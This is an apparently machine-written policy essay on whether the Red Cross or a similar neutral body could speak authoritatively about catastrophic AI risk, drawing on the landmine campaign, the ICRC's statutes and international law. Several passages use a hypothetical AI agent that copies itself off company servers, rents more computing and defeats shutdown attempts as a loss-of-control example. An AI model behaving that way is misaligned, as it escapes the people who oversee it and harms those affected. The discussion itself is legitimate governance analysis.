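# Which body could be an authoritative neutral voice on catastrophic AI risk?

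## What gives the Red Cross its authority, and what would AI risk require?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or lasting, society-wide harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Company executives, ministers, academics and campaigners all speak publicly about this risk, but most of them have an interest that a sceptic can point to. For example, a company may gain from a rule that burdens its competitors, or a government from one that slows a rival country. It is hard to name a body that the United States, China and the companies would all accept as disinterested.

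The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva, comes close to being an authoritative neutral voice on war. Its staff visit prisoners of war, trace missing people, treat the wounded and press armies to obey international humanitarian law, which limits what fighters may do. It has also helped to bring about bans on weapons, most clearly the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. That record makes it a natural model for a trusted voice on AI.

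### A private association with public tasks

Private individuals founded the ICRC in 1863 as an association under Swiss law, and that is still its legal form. Under the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), 15 to 25 members govern it. All are Swiss citizens, nearly all are volunteers, and sitting members choose new ones (co-option). Together they form the Assembly, in which no government has a seat. The Assembly sets strategy, approves the budget and can change the statutes by a two-thirds vote. According to the ICRC, it has had 17 members since April 2026.

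The ICRC's tasks, however, come from governments. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which virtually every state has joined, name the ICRC and give it specific tasks. Its delegates may enter prisoner-of-war camps and interview prisoners without witnesses, and in a civil war it may offer its services to each side. Debuf (2016), who wrote *Tools to do the job* as a legal adviser at the ICRC, calls the organisation a hybrid. Unlike an ordinary international organisation, it was not created by treaty and is not run by states. Debuf adds that even after 1949 no state suggested that governments take it over.

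Debuf argues that an all-Swiss committee protects the ICRC's neutrality, though it looks odd in a body that serves the whole world. A code of conduct bars Assembly members from high public office in Switzerland, from jobs in intergovernmental organisations and from work for anyone who favours a party to a conflict. The Swiss government has also guaranteed the ICRC's independence in a formal agreement. A committee drawn from any single country probably would not reassure people in the same way about AI, where ties to companies matter as much as nationality. Co-option, in which existing members choose new ones, may be the part worth copying, along with strict rules on outside ties, because it keeps appointments out of governments' hands.

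Funding is the weaker part of the arrangement. Voluntary contributions from states made up about 80% of the ICRC's budget when Debuf wrote. Swissinfo's *ICRC forced to cut 2,900 full-time positions worldwide* reported that the organisation had to plan for a 17% smaller budget in 2026 and the loss of 2,900 full-time posts. A body that depends on voluntary contributions can lose the staff who carry out its decisions even if it keeps full control over those decisions.

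### Confidentiality and the law that protects it

An ICRC delegate who visits a prison reports only to the authority that runs it. The ICRC's policy on responding to violations of the law of war, *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), explains that officials talk more candidly in private and that an organisation that keeps its findings confidential is more likely to be allowed back. This arrangement could break down if a court heard testimony from a delegate.

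That problem arose in the Simić case before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court. Prosecutors wanted to call a former ICRC interpreter who had accompanied delegates to places of detention and had approached the prosecutors voluntarily. They considered the testimony important for proving the guilt of some of the accused. The ICRC objected that warring parties would shut their prisons to it if they thought its staff might later give evidence. The prosecutors replied that nobody had proved this and that the court could in any case hear the witness under protective measures. The ICRC admitted that it could not fully verify its prediction, because its staff did not testify and so there was no past experience to check it against.

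The ICTY (1999) sided with the ICRC, so the interpreter never gave the evidence. The judges held that states, by joining the Geneva Conventions, had accepted a duty to keep information about the ICRC's work out of court proceedings. They found the same protection in customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. They declined to weigh the ICRC's interest against the needs of the trial because they understood the rule to leave no room for such balancing.

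This very strong privilege meant that the court went without testimony that prosecutors thought they needed against people accused of serious crimes. If an AI body had an equivalent right, it could learn of a dangerous system inside a company and no judge could make it share what it knew. Companies might let the body in for that reason.

The ICRC also signs status agreements with individual states. These typically protect its premises and archives from search, shield its staff from prosecution for what they do in their work, and exempt them from testifying. The ICRC had concluded 95 such agreements by 2015, on Debuf's count, and had legal privileges in 103 countries altogether; the ICRC's *Status update* puts the number of countries at 106. Unlike most charities and campaign groups, the ICRC can sign these agreements because it has international legal personality, which means it can hold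 rights and make agreements under international law in its own name.

At the United Nations, the ICRC began with the consultative status open to any suitable non-governmental organisation. In 1990 the General Assembly made it an observer, with access to the sessions of the Assembly and the Security Council. More than 130 states sponsored the resolution. The delegates of Italy, India and the United States insisted that the decision set no precedent, because the ICRC's treaty tasks made it unique. Three other bodies that are not conventional intergovernmental organisations have since obtained the same status, including the International Olympic Committee. Still, the delegates' argument shows that states thought they were recognising work the ICRC had already done for decades. A new AI body could not expect to start with that status.

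### Landmines, from the operating table to the treaty

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on it, handles it or catches a tripwire. It can stay live for decades after the fighting ends. The ICRC encountered mine injuries through its surgical teams. Coupland and Korver (1991), in *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, reviewed a year of records from two of the hospitals where those teams worked and found 757 patients with mine injuries.

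Most of the injuries fit one of three patterns. The 201 patients who had stood on a buried mine fared worst. They needed an average of 4.6 operations each, about three in four needed blood, and between them they lost 210 feet or legs. Fragments from a mine that exploded nearby had hit 369 others, whose wounds were more scattered and led to amputation much less often. Another 41 had been handling a mine, and most of them lost part or all of a hand. The records of the remaining 146 were too incomplete or ambiguous to classify.

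These figures cover only the people who reached a hospital, not everyone hurt by mines. Most patients had travelled for six hours or more, and only six of the 757 died in hospital. Coupland and Korver assumed that the worst injured never arrived and that some of the lightly injured were treated locally. They withheld the locations of the two hospitals on grounds of neutrality and impartiality, which made the data harder for outsiders to check. But the ICRC could collect the data only because both sides tolerated its surgeons. *Injury profile suffered by targets of antipersonnel improvised explosive devices*, a later medical paper, describes this clinical work as an important basis of the campaign against mines.

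Surgeons could show what mines did to bodies, but they could not answer officers who thought the weapon's military value justified the harm. In January 1994 the ICRC brought together national military experts, who unanimously defended the mine as a legitimate weapon without a viable alternative. The ICRC still came out in support of a total ban the following month. In 1995 it ran a public campaign for the ban, with a potential audience of over 700 million people. It had never run such a campaign before, according to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*.

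The ICRC also challenged the military case for landmines. For its study *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), the British brigadier Patrick Blagden examined 26 conflicts since 1940. He found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in the outcome, and few in which armies had used them as law and military doctrine require. At best, the mines had marginal tactical value under demanding conditions. In February 1996, serving and retired officers from eight countries, each acting in a personal capacity, unanimously endorsed the conclusions.

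A sceptic could fairly call the study advocacy, since the ICRC had chosen its position two years before it appeared. It also used only open sources, because the ICRC had no access to classified material. But the armed forces that believed in mines had apparently never systematically studied whether they worked. The ICRC published its cases and asked readers to send in evidence that contradicted them, which was a real advance on untested doctrine.

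The mine counts in circulation deserve less confidence. The 1996 study repeated a US State Department estimate of 84 million uncleared mines in 64 countries, and a United Nations projection that clearing them would take 1,100 years. The projection depends almost wholly on a mine count of that size, since clearers had removed about 85,000 mines in 1994, and at that rate 84 million would take roughly 990 years. Chris Giannou, medical coordinator of the ICRC's own campaign, put "over 100 million mines" first in a list of fictions in *Antipersonnel landmines* (Giannou, 1997). He argued that nobody knew the number and that it hardly mattered, because a field with ten mines is as useless to a farmer as one with ten thousand.

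Giannou also rejected the claim that most mine victims are civilians. In most wars of the time, most victims were military while the fighting lasted, and nearly all were civilians or mine clearers afterwards. The hospital records fit this reasonably well. Women, children under 16 and men over 50 made up about 30% of mine patients in one hospital and a smaller share in the other, though this count misses civilian men of fighting age. The corrections came from inside the campaign and appeared in a medical journal less than a week before governments met to sign the treaty.

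Other groups were campaigning for a ban on landmines before the ICRC was. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* recounts that six non-governmental organisations launched their effort for a worldwide ban in 1992, and that the International Campaign to Ban Landmines became Canada's main partner outside government. Talks under an existing weapons convention ended in May 1996 with new restrictions but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. The invitation surprised the governments there. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) records that the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, the campaign and the United Nations Secretary-General all backed it at once.

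Governments then negotiated the treaty, and Austria wrote the drafts. Norway convened the final conference in Oslo, which Jakob Selebi of South Africa chaired. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote where consensus failed, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for an exception to cover Korea and did not get it. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 121 governments signed the treaty according to Maslen and Herby, or 122 according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.

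The ICRC was an observer without a vote in Oslo, and its influence came from what it had argued beforehand. Together with the campaign to ban landmines, it had pressed governments to remove the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine because states could exploit its ambiguity, and Austria removed it. The ICRC had also urged states not to let arguments about verification delay the ban, arguing that earlier weapon bans had held up well without inspectors.

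The ICRC's share of the credit for the treaty is difficult to judge. Maslen and Herby, who both worked for the ICRC, give weight to political will, Selebi's chairing and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. It may be fair to credit campaigners with the pressure, governments with the deadline and the votes, and the ICRC with medical evidence and legal advice that defence ministries could not easily dismiss as partisan. The treaty did not settle the matter permanently. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia.

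### Neutrality without silence

A neutral body takes no side between rival parties, and those parties believe this. The ICRC's neutrality covers political controversies as well as fighting. A public campaign against a weapon might seem to break this neutrality when many governments oppose the campaign.

The ICRC could call for a ban on anti-personnel mines without accusing anyone in particular, because almost every army had them and a ban would require the same sacrifice of every side in every war. But under its 2005 policy, it publicly condemns a specific party only if four conditions all hold: the violations are major and repeated or likely to be repeated; its delegates saw them or have reliable and verifiable sources; confidential approaches have failed; and publicity would help the people affected. Even when these conditions aren't all met, it may announce that its private talks with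 a party are going badly, so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval.

The prosecutors in the Simić case argued that such public statements were hard to reconcile with the ICRC's claim to confidentiality. The ICTY judges were unconvinced. The ICRC did not publicly attribute specific violations to specific persons, and the judges saw this restraint as a sign of its commitment to neutrality.

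The same distinction would be harder to maintain with AI because a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems. Even a generally worded call to prohibit some class of system could mainly affect three or four identifiable firms, or one country more than another. The ICRC never had this difficulty with mines. An AI body would have to word its proposals very carefully, and it would need a reputation for neutrality in both countries before making any.

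### Why AI catastrophes may fall outside war

The ICRC's treaty tasks concern armed conflict. Lawyers usually consider it an armed conflict when states use armed force against each other, or when organised armed groups fight a government or one another over a prolonged period. Each of the three routes can lead to an AI catastrophe without meeting that test, as some hypothetical cases show.

Misuse means that people use an AI system to cause harm. Suppose a few cult members use one to design a contagious virus, then make the virus in a rented laboratory and release it. Millions might die, but there would be no opposing forces and no prisoners to visit. Police and health authorities would be in charge.

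In a malfunction, nobody intends harm. Suppose electricity grid operators in several countries rely on the same AI system to balance supply and demand, and an error in it cuts power across a continent for weeks in midwinter. Lawyers would argue about negligence and product safety.

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Suppose a company's AI agent copies itself to computers outside the company, earns money to rent more, and defeats every attempt to shut it down. It might do great damage, but it would be neither a state nor an armed group under the current law of war.

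All three could also happen during a war, and the ICRC's ordinary mandate would then cover at least some of the consequences. How far it may act outside war depends on its statutes and on what states will tolerate. A body responsible for catastrophic AI risk would need a clear mandate that also applies in peacetime.

The difference in available evidence may matter more than the legal one. When Coupland and Korver wrote, the victims were already in hospital. A body warning of catastrophic AI risk can't wait for the same kind of proof without speaking too late, so it will have to argue from laboratory tests, near misses and smaller accidents. People who dislike its conclusions will be able to reply that the disaster has never happened.

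### Six criteria

The history of the ICRC suggests six things to ask of any body that might play a comparable part for AI.

| Criterion | What a body needs in order to meet it |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | It takes no side between rival states or companies, and the rivals believe this |
| Independence | No government, company or funder directs what it does |
| Evidence access | It can obtain first-hand facts, including ones that companies or states keep secret |
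| Legal standing | It has a recognised place in law: a mandate, legal personality, weight in court, or power to start a formal procedure |
| Freedom to call for a rule | It may state publicly that the law should prohibit or restrict something |
| Speed | It can speak soon enough after new evidence appears for the statement to matter |

Neutrality and independence often occur together, but a body can have either without the other. A foundation with its own endowment may be independent and still campaign openly for one side. A committee of government delegates may be neutral because it carefully balances every bloc, but it isn't independent if each delegate follows instructions from home.

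AI differs most from landmines in access to evidence. The ICRC's doctors could count amputations without permission from the makers of the mines. The facts about an AI system, such as what it did in testing before release or how close it came to getting around its safeguards, are held on a company's servers. To see them, an outside body needs the company's agreement or a law that compels disclosure. The ICRC's experience with prisons is therefore a better guide than its experience with mines, and it suggests that the body would have to promise confidentiality to get access.

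The ICRC's legal standing rests on the law of war, but other fields of law offer different forms of standing. Unlike most scientific advisory bodies, the ICRC is also free to call for a rule. Those bodies usually produce assessments, which synthesize scientific evidence without recommending policy. An assessment can help make the case for a ban, as the data on mine injuries did, but someone else then has to call for the ban. In 1994 the ICRC did so itself, within a month after national military experts told it that mines were indispensable.

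The ICRC's record on speed is mixed. A little over two years passed between the injury paper and the call for a ban, and almost four more before governments signed. That was quick for a treaty on mines, which kill steadily over decades, but AI developers release new models several times a year. The ICRC also usually exhausts private persuasion before it condemns anyone in public, and in the case of the escaped agent there might not be time for that.

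## Could the Red Cross itself speak about AI risks outside war?

The tasks that treaties give the ICRC concern armed conflict, but it writes its own statutes and no government has to approve them. If it wanted to take on catastrophic AI risk in peacetime, it would first have to find its authority in those statutes.

### What the statutes allow

The preamble to the ICRC's statutes, last amended in February 2025, says its "exclusively humanitarian mission" is to protect and assist victims of armed conflict and "other situations of violence". The statutes don't define the second phrase, but the ICRC uses it for violence that falls short of war, such as riots, gang fighting and political repression. A software error that cut power across a continent would clearly fall outside it, since nobody would be attacking anybody. A cult's release of an engineered virus would certainly be violent, though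 the authorities would still treat it as a crime and an epidemic. An AI agent that has escaped from its developer is the hardest case to place. If it crippled hospitals, one might call that violence, but a useful warning would have to come before it had hurt anyone.

Article 4 sets out the ICRC's role, and two of its clauses are less restrictive than the preamble. One requires the ICRC to carry out mandates from the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. The Conference is the highest assembly of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which consists of the ICRC, 191 National Societies such as the American Red Cross, and their International Federation. Under the Movement's statutes (1986), states that have joined the Geneva Conventions attend the Conference as full members, and each delegation has one vote.

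A mandate from the Conference would be valuable because governments would have agreed to it, or at least not blocked it. But the Conference can assign a mandate only within the limits of the ICRC's statutes, which it cannot change. A mandate on AI would also probably have to wait until 2028, because the Conference normally meets every four years and last met in October 2024.

The other clause, Article 4(2), requires no vote. It allows the ICRC to take humanitarian initiatives that fit its role as a neutral and independent intermediary, and to consider "any question requiring examination by such an institution".

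The ICRC's Assembly could also amend its own statutes if 12 of its 17 members agreed, after discussing the change at two separate meetings. However, the ICRC may not take any decision that contradicts the Movement's statutes, which repeat most of Article 4 almost word for word and can be amended only by a two-thirds majority at the International Conference. An amendment that turned the ICRC into a general disaster agency would probably contradict them, but one that only spelled out what Article 4(2) implies probably would not.

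### Whether loss of control fits

The case for including peacetime loss of control starts with Article 4(2), which covers "any question" that needs a neutral institution. A technology that companies in two rival countries are racing to build fits that test better than most things. Article 4(2) is also not limited to war, and the drafters included such a limit where they wanted one: the ICRC's task of preparing new humanitarian law covers only law "applicable in armed conflicts". Article 4's list of tasks is open-ended too, since it begins with "in particular". And the preamble commits the ICRC to preventing suffering by promoting "universal humanitarian principles" as well as humanitarian law.

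A cautious lawyer would reply that a general clause should be read in light of the whole document. If "any question" had no limits, the ICRC could take positions on asteroid strikes and bank failures, and the preamble would be pointless. The Movement also assigns relief for disaster victims mainly to the Federation. Finally, the principle of neutrality forbids the whole Movement to engage in political or ideological controversies, and many politicians would consider the regulation of AI companies to be one.

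The division of labour is less strict in practice than in the formal rules. After the earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, the ICRC quickly mobilised to support the relief effort. But helping people after a disaster is easier to defend than warning about one that may never happen.

On balance, Article 4(2) seems to permit the ICRC to study loss of control and state a view on it. It's a weak basis for a more permanent role, because it doesn't oblige anyone else to cooperate. The Geneva Conventions require states to let ICRC delegates visit prisoner-of-war camps, but an AI company could refuse to show them its test results.

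Any member of the International Conference, including a single state that objected, could also ask the Conference for a final decision on what the Movement's statutes mean. Between Conferences, a Standing Commission of nine people, two of them from the ICRC, settles such disputes. If the ICRC acted without first consulting the major powers, it could face a formal ruling against it.

The ICRC's mandate already covers one kind of loss of control, because its tasks extend to the victims of armed conflicts and of their "direct results". If an army released an autonomous cyber weapon during a war and it spread out of control into hospitals in countries at peace, the ICRC could reasonably speak about that. It could also warn of such an event beforehand.

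### What the ICRC says about AI now

The ICRC already speaks often about AI, but almost always about its use by armed forces. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists three applications that concern the organisation: autonomous weapons, systems that help commanders make decisions, and cyber operations.

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to agree bans and restrictions by 2026. They renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people on their own. *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reported that the ICRC wants to ban only autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and those that directly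 target human beings. Experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted a person.

The ICRC is therefore willing to call for a rule before anyone has documented the worst harm. It did not have to act that early on landmines. The results so far are modest. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing rules but did not decide whether they would be binding.

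Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, warned the UN Security Council in the speech *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight* that AI systems used in military decisions work so fast, and people defer to them so readily, that commanders may approve whatever the software recommends. Droege also described how AI could find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computers, with the danger of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation.

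The ICRC comes closest to discussing loss of control over AI when it addresses cyber operations. In *Global Mechanism on ICTs*, a July statement to a UN forum, Schreuer (2026) asked states to consider whether existing law protects people well enough against increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities, or whether they need additional limits. In November, Spoljaric told the Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control, according to the ICRC's title for the speech. Much of this language would easily apply to a civilian AI system that its developer could no longer stop. But both statements concern war, and the ICRC does not appear to have published anything about an AI catastrophe in peacetime.

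Droege's speech suggests a reason for this that has little to do with the statutes. Droege based the argument on what ICRC delegates had seen on battlefields over 160 years, rather than on what the promoters of new weapons had promised. Promoters presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. The ICRC can contradict such claims because its staff have treated the victims, but it has no comparable experience of AI laboratories.

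### The Movement's meeting in December 2026

The Council of Delegates includes the ICRC, the Federation and the National Societies, but not governments. It was due to meet in Geneva on 3 and 4 December 2026 and could have taken up peacetime AI risk. The Council may refer a matter to the International Conference or to any part of the Movement, and it may set up a body of its own by a two-thirds majority.

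None of the five draft resolutions on its agenda was on that subject. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Documents* for the meeting lists drafts on digital technology in humanitarian work, cities, harmful information, the legal footing of National Societies and respect for the law of war. It includes later versions of the drafts but no adopted texts. The first drafts, from June, show what the Movement set out to address, but their wording was not final. The title of the resolution on the law of war, for example, has since changed from "Restoring humanity" to "Preserving humanity".

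The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's June draft on technology, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (2026), is mostly about how Red Cross organisations should choose, buy and secure their own digital tools. The risks it covers include data breaches, surveillance and the exclusion of people without access to technology. One clause encourages the Movement to champion the responsible creation and use of AI with "guardrails", but ties those guardrails to humanitarian work. Another asks Red Cross organisations to press technology developers to take humanitarian concerns into account. The draft also proposes a working group with members from many disciplines and regions, which would report back to the Council. The group's proposed task does not include catastrophic risk, though a future Council could add it.

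The June draft on the law of war, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Restoring humanity* (2026), came with a "solemn appeal" to states and fighters to obey the rules. The Movement issued the appeal on 2 December, as announced in ICRC's *Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement issues solemn appeal* (2026). The draft records that 387 humanitarian workers died by violence in 2025, 35 of them from the Movement. It expresses the fear that continued disregard for the law would put "the very future of civilization at risk", so the Movement is willing to speak about danger on that scale. But the draft mentions AI only in recalling a 2024 resolution about weapons.

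### The Federation and the proposed Global Compact

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) does not have the ICRC's difficulty with peacetime. Its purpose includes preventing human suffering, and the Movement's statutes charge it with bringing relief "by all available means to all disaster victims". Neither phrase is limited to war or violence, so its work would cover a pandemic from an engineered virus or a long power failure. The International Conference also already deals with disasters outside war. The IFRC reported that in 2024 the Conference adopted a resolution with governments on protecting people from extreme weather, including action before a disaster strikes.

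The Federation is less independent than the ICRC. Its members are the National Societies, which must keep their autonomy but also serve as auxiliaries to their governments in humanitarian work. In each country the Federation must act through the National Society or with its agreement. If it wanted to investigate an AI accident in California or Shenzhen, it would need the consent of the American or the Chinese Red Cross, and neither would find it easy to embarrass its own government. The Federation also could not simply claim the ICRC's protection against giving evidence in court, because the judges in the Simić case based that protection on the ICRC's particular role under the Geneva Conventions.

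The Federation has nevertheless associated itself more closely than the ICRC with efforts to address extreme AI risks. On 6 July 2026 it co-hosted the launch of a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in its Geneva auditorium. ICT4Peace's *Launch of The Essential Convergence* (2026) lists the other hosts as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the ICT4Peace Foundation and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. The speakers included Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines.

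The proposal comes from Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), which covers four extreme risks: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control. The Compact would focus on AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that permanently escapes control. States would keep their own laws and agree on minimum safeguards, with no central regulator. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) lists testing before release, protecting the files that make up a trained model, and reporting incidents among the safeguards that national policies are starting to share.

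Sundeep Waslekar, the think tank's president, suggested at the launch that countries could treat a model as high-risk above a computing threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, which normally refers to the number of calculations used in training. They could also keep a shared register of dangerous incidents. Under the proposal, countries without leading AI companies could use their purchasing power, market size and minerals to bargain over which systems enter their markets, which the report calls "demand-side governance".

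The claim of convergence may be too optimistic. Two governments can each require safety tests at home and still refuse to share the results with each other. A computing threshold also misses any later model that reaches the same ability with less computing. The register is the more promising idea for a neutral body, because rival states would have to trust whoever kept it with embarrassing reports. The Federation might be able to keep it if governments and companies agreed to supply the reports.

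It is less clear how far the Federation supports the Compact. According to ICT4Peace's account of the launch, the heads of several organisations, including the Federation, offered to support carrying out the recommendations. But the account quotes Jagan Chapagain, the Federation's Secretary General, as saying only that humanitarian values, including neutrality, "must be at the centre" of decisions about such powerful technologies, with no mention of the Compact. Greminger (2026), in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, went much further, naming loss of control as an existential risk and calling the Compact common sense. Thomas Greminger thanked the Federation for its cooperation, but he was speaking for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The Federation does not seem to have published its own endorsement, so it is safest to describe it as a host and sympathetic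 speaker.

### Expertise, money and access

Critics could fairly object that neither organisation knows much about AI. The ICRC talks to technology companies, but mainly about the law of war, including how their products might harm civilians and when supporting an army could make a data centre a lawful target. Judging whether a new model would resist being shut down takes very different expertise.

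The ICRC could hire or commission the expertise it lacks, as it did for Blagden's study of landmines. Outside specialists might understand a company's test results better than ICRC staff, but they would also need permission to see them.

Money is a more immediate problem, as the ICRC is already cutting staff. Its *Renewed Appeal 2026* (September 2026) warned that chronic underfunding increasingly threatened its ability to help people. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *United for Humanity* (2025), the concept note for the December meeting, described the international humanitarian system as "being dismantled". Donors would want to know why the ICRC was recruiting AI specialists just after laying off staff.

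A unit of ten or twenty people would cost very little compared with a field operation. The ICRC could fund it through separate contributions, including private ones, which its statutes allow. But the donors most interested in the subject are likely to be AI companies, people who made fortunes from them, and foundations with firm opinions about the risk, and a sceptic could point to money from any of them to question the unit's independence. A pooled fund with many small contributors would be safer but slower to raise.

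The danger to the ICRC's access in war zones deserves the most weight, because prisoners and wounded people would suffer from a mistake. Pierre Krähenbühl, the ICRC's director-general, said in August 2026 that access had become "very difficult" in many conflicts and that building relations and trust took patient work, according to Xinhua's *ICRC highlights urgent need to address global humanitarian crisis* (2026). Governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic asset. A government that felt the ICRC was trying to slow its AI industry could delay visas or stop answering requests to visit prisons, without having to say why.

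The ICRC's record on nuclear weapons is the best reply. In *We must put the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, a speech in New York on 30 November, Spoljaric (2026) backed a treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined. The next day the ICRC (2026) and the Federation made a joint statement to the same conference. If the ICRC can oppose the most important weapons of the most powerful states and still work with their governments, a carefully worded call for limits on uncontrollable AI might not harm it much either.

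The comparison is limited because governments have long accepted that the ICRC speaks about weapons, even when they dislike what it says, but they have not accepted that it speaks about commercial software. The ICRC would be much safer if the US and Chinese governments both asked it to examine the question. Without that invitation, it would risk its access to prisoners by speaking about a subject on which it has no evidence of its own.

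## What can legal standing mean outside the law of war?

The Red Cross could probably take a position on peacetime AI risk, but it would have much less law to argue from than it had in the landmine campaign. There, it could tell governments that a ban followed from rules they had already accepted.

### The rules behind the landmine ban

Two rules of the law of war mattered most. One prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military target. Mines, for example, injure both soldiers and farmers. The other prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what a military aim requires. Governments put that idea into a treaty in 1868, when they agreed to give up small exploding bullets. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, called both rules cardinal principles and held that they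 bind every state, whatever treaties it has joined.

These rules did not settle the argument about mines, because an officer could still answer that a mapped and fenced minefield keeps civilians out. But everyone knew that the relevant facts were whom mines injured, how badly, and what armies gained from them. The ICRC's hospital records covered the injuries, and Blagden's study covered the military gain. Governments then cited both principles in the preamble to the 1997 treaty.

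Peacetime law offers nearly as good a legal standing as the law of war for one route to an AI catastrophe, biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop or make these weapons in any circumstances and obliges them to stop people on their territory from doing so. Both the United States and China have joined it. A body worried that an AI system could help a cult make a virus could therefore argue that governments already have a duty to prevent this. No such treaty covers malfunction or loss of control, so a body would have to rely on more general law for those risks.

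### The duty to prevent harm across borders

A state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other countries. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, had done to crops and timber in Washington State. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters.

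Lawyers call this standard "due diligence." A government that takes all reasonable measures meets it even if the harm happens. For AI, those measures might include requiring tests before a company trains or releases a dangerous system, and quickly warning other countries if one escapes.

In July 2025 the ICJ gave an opinion on what states must do about climate change. It confirmed that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is part of customary law and covers greenhouse gas emissions. It also treated the available scientific information as one factor in how much care a state must take. Once a neutral body had published a well-supported warning about a type of AI system, a government could not easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

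The duty may not cover software, though. Most of the cases concern pollution or other physical dangers. Britain and the United States have said that state practice does not yet establish a binding rule of due diligence for cyberspace, and most leading AI companies are American. The duty also binds governments, so a company's conduct could lead to a breach only if its government failed to supervise it.

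Getting compensation would be harder still. A state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its injury, as CMS's *ICJ issues Landmark Advisory Opinion on State Obligations regarding Climate Change* explains. If an AI agent copied itself through computers in thirty countries before damaging a hospital in another, lawyers could argue for years over whose negligence caused the damage. States that suffered no injury can't claim compensation for themselves, according to Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*. They may only demand that a breach of certain climate obligations stop, because states owe those obligations to the international community as a whole. No court has recognised an equivalent obligation for AI.

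### Human rights law

Human rights law can apply even when harm stays within one country. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states must protect the right to life. The UN committee that monitors the covenant says this duty includes protecting people from reasonably foreseeable threats from private companies. A government that let electricity grids depend on an untested AI system might therefore breach its duties to its own citizens.

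Climate cases show that courts will apply these rights to a danger that is widespread and partly in the future. The ICJ counted human rights law as part of the "most directly relevant applicable law" on climate, according to *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld. The commentary connects the opinion to a case against Switzerland that the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2024. An association of older Swiss women argued that the heat endangered them and that their government was doing too little. The association won, but the court rejected the separate claims of four individual women because they had not shown that they were affected severely enough.

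The Swiss case relied on decades of climate science and on emissions targets that Switzerland had set and missed. No comparable evidence or targets exist for loss of control. The law also mainly lets people bring claims against the government of the place where they live. A patient in Nairobi harmed by an escaped American AI system would struggle to sue the United States, which has long maintained that the covenant does not protect people outside its territory. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

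### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the European Union (EU). Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only one of these sources that governments wrote with AI in mind. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the EU and 11 other non-members, including the United States and Japan, joined the negotiations, and the organisation's ministers adopted the text in May 2024.

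Governments that join must identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses they find incompatible with those values. This would help a neutral body call for a rule, because it could ask each government whether it had considered banning a particular use and what it had concluded.

The convention lets each government either apply the main obligations to private firms or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to work that protects national security. It also mostly exempts research on unreleased systems, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If an agent escaped during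 a company's internal tests, lawyers would first have to argue about whether the research exemption applied.

Support for the convention is growing slowly. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. The United States signed in 2024, but signing alone does not oblige it to carry out the convention's duties. China took no part in the negotiations.

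All this law is about what governments should do. None of it makes a type of AI system unlawful in itself, as the law of war can do with a type of weapon. A body that relied on it would often have to say that a particular government was failing, usually the American or Chinese one. It could avoid some of this difficulty by proposing a new rule for everyone, such as a ban on releasing systems that their developers cannot shut down, and citing the existing duties as reasons to adopt it.

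### Mandates and legal personality

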